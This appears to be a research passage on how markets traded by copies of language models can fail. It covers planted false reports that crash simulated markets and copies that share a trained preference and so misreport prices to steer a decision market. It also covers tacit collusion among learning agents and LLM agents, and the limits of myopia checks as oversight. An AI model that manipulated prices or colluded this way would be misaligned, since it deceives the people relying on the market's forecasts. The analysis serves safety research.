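Wang and Saxena argue that people react to news in more varied ways than copies do. One trader sells at once, another looks for a second source and a third is away from the desk, so some people are still willing to take the other side of a trade. When the researchers gave the Emulex release to three 2026 models, all three sold their entire position. This is consistent with the argument, but nobody gave human traders the same task for comparison. A search found no study comparing how people and language models forecast or trade after seeing the same planted report.

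### Markets where the copies read false news

Two simulations have tested how false information affects a whole market, though both markets traded a stock-like asset. Ross and colleagues' copies made the price more accurate when they could see the asset's fair value. In a further test, the researchers gave every agent comments in each round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower one. The price then became less accurate as the number of copies increased. When all the traders were copies, the average price error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone.

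Replacing neutral comments with false ones cut the share of the copies' orders that pushed the price toward fair value from 100 percent to 68 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test was harsh because the comments were unanimous and contained instructions as well as claims. The market also had no informed outsiders who could profit from the copies' mistake.

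The simulation in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* did include such outsiders, in the form of value traders, who buy when a stock looks cheap. Wang and Saxena recorded how language models reacted to a false headline, then simulated hundreds of agents that reacted the same way. The value traders could trade against these agents. The table shows how often the market crashed when the agents followed a DeepSeek model's decisions, with other models added in one row.

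| Market | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 93% | 100% |
| Half the demand from value traders | 100% | 100% |
| Twice the demand from value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Only half of the agents see the headline | 0% | 100% |
| Three different models | 92% | 100% |
| Agents trade on different schedules | 0% | 13% |

Value traders could absorb the selling only up to a point. Doubling their demand protected the market against 200 agents but not 400. In deeper markets, it took proportionally more agents to cause a crash. The outcome depended on how much the misled agents sold at once compared with how much the others could buy. Mixing models barely helped. Putting agents on different schedules helped much more, although 600 agents still crashed the market in 97 percent of runs.

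Automatic trading halts and loss limits outside the language model prevented the crashes. Similar controls in a prediction market would keep misled copies from trading, but they might also stop well-informed copies from correcting a price.

Copies that miss a false report can still react to the trades of copies that saw it. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, simulated a market in which AI agents set prices for competing firms. Misleading commentary shown to one firm's agent also affected its rivals, which saw only the resulting prices. A false report's influence could spread the same way in a prediction market if copies defer to the market price.

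A search found no experiment that planted false news in a prediction market of language-model agents. The stock simulations may exaggerate the danger, because a prediction contract eventually pays 1 or 0. An outsider who knows the report is false can hold the contract until it settles, even if the copies never change their minds. In the example with b at 100, each correction from 0.60 to 0.30 earns the outsider 18.4 on average. Anyone who can check the report for less than that has a reason to do so, in line with Hanson and Oprea's argument. But the outsider needs enough cash to keep trading longer than the copies can.

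## What if the copies themselves gain from a wrong price?

A planted report fools copies that are trying to forecast honestly, but copies could also know the right probability and prefer a different price. Suppose a company uses a market to choose between two suppliers, and training has left the model with a preference for one of them, so every copy has the same outside incentive. In the flu example, Bob could discount the vaccine maker's trades because he had no stake of his own. If Bob is another copy, he also gains from the false price and may not correct it, even when he could make money by doing so.

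### Markets that choose an action

The risk is most direct in a decision market, Robin Hanson's idea for using market prices to choose an action. Each possible action has its own market, whose price is an estimate of the chance of a good result if the decision maker takes that action. After trading ends, the decision maker picks the action with the highest price. Only that action's market settles, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the others. Traders in the other markets get their money back.

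*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows that lying can be profitable in a decision market even for a trader who doesn't care which action wins. A manager will hire whichever developer, A or B, has the higher price for finishing on time. The prices are 0.60 for A and 0.80 for B, and an expert believes that A's should be 0.70 and that B's is right. If the expert only corrects A's price, the manager still hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B's price down to 0.65, the manager hires A, and with b at 100 the expert expects to earn 2.2 from correcting A's price. The lie about B costs the expert nothing, because B isn't hired and B's market never settles.

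Their remedy is for the manager to choose at random occasionally and to divide each trader's profit or loss by the probability of the choice that came up. If the manager hires the favorite with probability 0.95 and the other developer with probability 0.05, profits and losses on the other developer are multiplied by 20, which exactly makes up for how rarely that market settles. Each market then has the same expected payoff as if it were certain to settle, so influencing the choice no longer helps.

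| | Expert's expected profit if the manager always hires the favorite | Expected profit with occasional random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Honest about both | 0 | 2.2 |
| Pushes B down to 0.65 | 2.2 | −3.3 |

Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that honesty can be the single best policy for each trade only if every action has some chance of being chosen. In a market that opens at 0.50, the operator's maximum loss rises from 69 to nearly 1,400 if the unlikely developer is chosen. The manager must also actually hire the worse developer one time in twenty, and the researchers doubt that anyone would believe a promise to do so.

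They leave out traders who prefer one of the actions. With random choice, the lie about B costs the expert 5.4 and raises A's chance of being hired by 0.90, so a copy that values A being hired at more than about 6 will still lie. A trader with no stake could earn 5.4 by restoring B's price, but a copy with that preference would lose more than this from A's lower chance of being hired. The operator can raise the cost of lying by choosing a larger b, but a strong enough preference will still outweigh it.

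### Paying forecasters to beat each other

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, seeks a way to get honest advice without having the decision maker choose at random. One difficulty is that a lone forecaster scores better when the decision maker takes an action whose outcome is easier to predict. Suppose option 1 succeeds with probability 0.50 and option 2 with probability 0.25, and the forecaster's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it reports both probabilities honestly, the decision maker takes option 1 and its expected score is −69.3. If it instead claims that option 1 succeeds with probability 0.20, and is honest about option 2, the decision maker takes option 2 and its expected score rises to −56.2.

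Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and subtract the average score of the others from each one's own:

score of forecaster i = s(pᵢ) − average of s(pⱼ) over the other forecasters

Here, s is the ordinary score and p is the forecast for the action taken. An unpredictable action lowers everyone's ordinary score equally, so the effect cancels out. When the forecasters disagree about an action, the decision maker believes the more favorable forecast.

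If both forecasters understate option 1 at 0.20, each scores 0. If one switches to an honest forecast of 0.50, the decision maker takes option 1, and the honest forecaster expects to beat the other by 22.3. Lying together is therefore not an equilibrium. Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and gets honest forecasts for it.

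Copies with the same data share their beliefs, but the proof also assumes that each forecaster treats the other's report as fixed. A copy might instead expect the other copy to report whatever it reports. Two identical forecasts always score 0, so a copy that reasons this way expects the same score whether or not it lies. Even a slight preference for option 2 would then make it lie. A copy that treats the other's report as fixed gives up 22.3 by going along with the lie, so it would do so only if its preference for option 2 were worth more than that.

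Hudson trained small neural networks on a toy problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. In one version, each network competed against a copy of its own forecast and learned to forecast honestly. A network trained without an opponent learned to steer the decision maker toward predictable actions. But the training procedure held the opponent's forecast fixed while it adjusted the network. This assumes that one forecast can change without the other, which may not hold for copies. The experiment also didn't test copies that reason about each other, and the networks had no stake in the decision apart from their scores.

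In *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020), one model predicts what a person will finally believe about a question. An adversary then offers the argument that will move the person furthest from that prediction. The first model revises its prediction, and the process repeats until the prediction stops changing. The developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

Hubinger compares the adversary to a trader who can change the probability of an event. If the price is 0.40 and the trader knows an argument that will raise the probability to 0.60, buying "yes" before making it earns an expected return of 50 percent. When no such trade is left, the price accounts for every argument anyone could make.

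The scheme requires both models to be myopic, so that each optimizes only its score on the current step. An adversary that planned ahead could release its information in small pieces to collect more reward. Hubinger also accepts that people may find some false arguments more convincing than true ones.

A shared preference would cause a different failure. If both models favor the person choosing supplier A, the adversary can leave out A's faults, and the predictor can correctly forecast that the misled person will choose A. Truly myopic models wouldn't sacrifice their scores this way, but Hubinger suggests using the predictor to help check both models for myopia, which is weak protection if the predictor shares the preference. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts the method to teams of language models and suggests preventing long-term scheming by using agents that have no access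 to past information, but copies with the same preference could still act alike without any memory.

### Collusion without an agreement

Traders with no interest in any decision may also gain by cooperating. Economists call this tacit collusion when competitors do it without an agreement.

*Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) studies two traders who also influence the outcome, such as students who bet on a course's rating and then rate it. Alice and Bob each have a private opinion of the course. Alice trades once, then Bob trades once, and then each votes 0 or 1. The contract pays the average vote. If Bob is certain to trade, Alice can move an LMSR price from 0.50 to 0.80, after which Bob moves it to 1 and both vote 1. With b at 100, she earns 47.0 and he earns 22.3. She stops at 0.80 because beyond that point Bob would earn more by moving the price back to 0.50 and voting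 0.

The price predicts the votes perfectly but contains little information about the course. Alice's trades become informative again only if Bob is likely enough to stay out of the market and vote honestly. In two worked examples, the probability that he does so has to exceed 83 and 96 percent, respectively. Agents that bet on projects they also work on would be in a similar position. They wouldn't need to be copies, since Alice's trade already shows Bob how she will vote.

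*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies informed traders that can't affect the outcome. They are reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, not language models. Without communicating or being designed to collude, they learned to trade less on their information, which made prices less informative and earned them more than competing traders would earn.

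In Kyle's market, informed traders can earn more by holding back. Two who trade separately move the price two thirds of the way to the right value. If they act as one and the market maker keeps the same price-impact coefficient, they move it only halfway and together earn an eighth more. Holding back has no such benefit with an LMSR market maker, because the traders' total expected profit is highest when the price ends at the right probability.

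Each colluding trader could earn more by cheating, which here means trading more, so a cartel normally needs some way to punish cheats. Dou and colleagues find that when there is little noise trading, the algorithms use strategies in which a suspicious price triggers punishment. When there is more, the collusion comes from a flaw in how the algorithms learn. Bad luck makes some large orders look unprofitable, and the algorithms stop trying them too soon.

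In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested directly whether traders punish a rival for cheating. They duplicated a running market, forced one trader in the duplicate to cheat for one period, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions. Learning algorithms like those of Dou and colleagues held back almost as much as a full cartel would, but the rival didn't react to the cheating, and cheating was profitable. Traders with the same flaw can therefore produce a cartel's prices without anyone enforcing them.

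Tran and Yu also put language models, including GPT-5.5, into Kyle's market and instructed them to maximize profit. The models earned no more than competing traders would, and none punished cheating unless told to. When traders running on Qwen3-8B could message each other, about 80 percent of the messages proposed acting together. But none contained a threat, and no trader responded when another cheated.

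Training produced a limited exception in a different game, where two firms set prices. Tran and Yu trained a small Qwen model against a rival that often undercut it, and the model learned to match the rival's price. They then had two copies of the trained model compete. In four of nine training runs, the copies kept prices high and matched a 10 percent cut closely enough to make it unprofitable, but cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable. The copies could therefore enforce a cartel that nobody had trained them to form, but it was not very stable.

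### Does sharing a model make collusion more likely?

Evidence from other markets suggests that the choice of model matters more than whether the agents share it. In Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), four firms set prices using inexpensive versions of Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT. When all four firms ran on Claude, they captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. The figure was 72 percent for Gemini, 24 percent for DeepSeek and zero for GPT, whose prices drifted too high to be profitable. Markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive on average, although those with a different model for each firm were significantly less so. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, found that sellers running on different models were not always less prone to collusion than sellers sharing one.

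Copies can also behave differently when their circumstances differ. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 ran five firms of different sizes, and the firms' strategies varied. All five still earned at least as much as they would have in competition. But high profits alone don't prove collusion, since *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* found that agents can simply fail to reach the competitive price.

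There is a good argument that copies with separate accounts would compete. Each copy's owner tells it to maximize its own profit, and one copy's gain doesn't help another copy's owner. Even a preference from training may be too weak to overcome this. Suppose each of a hundred copies values hiring developer A at 1, and the manager occasionally chooses at random. Pushing B's price down to 0.65 would cost a single copy 5.4 for an expected benefit of 0.9. If the other copies had already pushed it down, any one copy could earn 5.4 by restoring the price and would lose only the 0.9 in expected benefit.

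This argument also assumes that each copy treats the others' choices as fixed. If every copy instead expects the rest to do as it does, each can expect to pay about 0.05 to help make the price wrong and gain 0.9. The experiments with language models don't show which way copies would reason, because those agents were competing for profit and had no stake in a decision based on the price. They are better evidence about ordinary trading than about how copies trade when they all prefer the same decision.

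A trader without that preference has a reason to correct the price, whatever model they use, but the copies need less cash to move the price than the trader needs to move it back. With b at 100, pushing B's price from 0.80 to 0.65 takes 21, while pushing it back takes 56. If the manager always hires the favorite and the copies succeed in getting A hired, B's market never settles. The copies and the honest trader then both get their money back, so the trader earns nothing for trying to correct the price.
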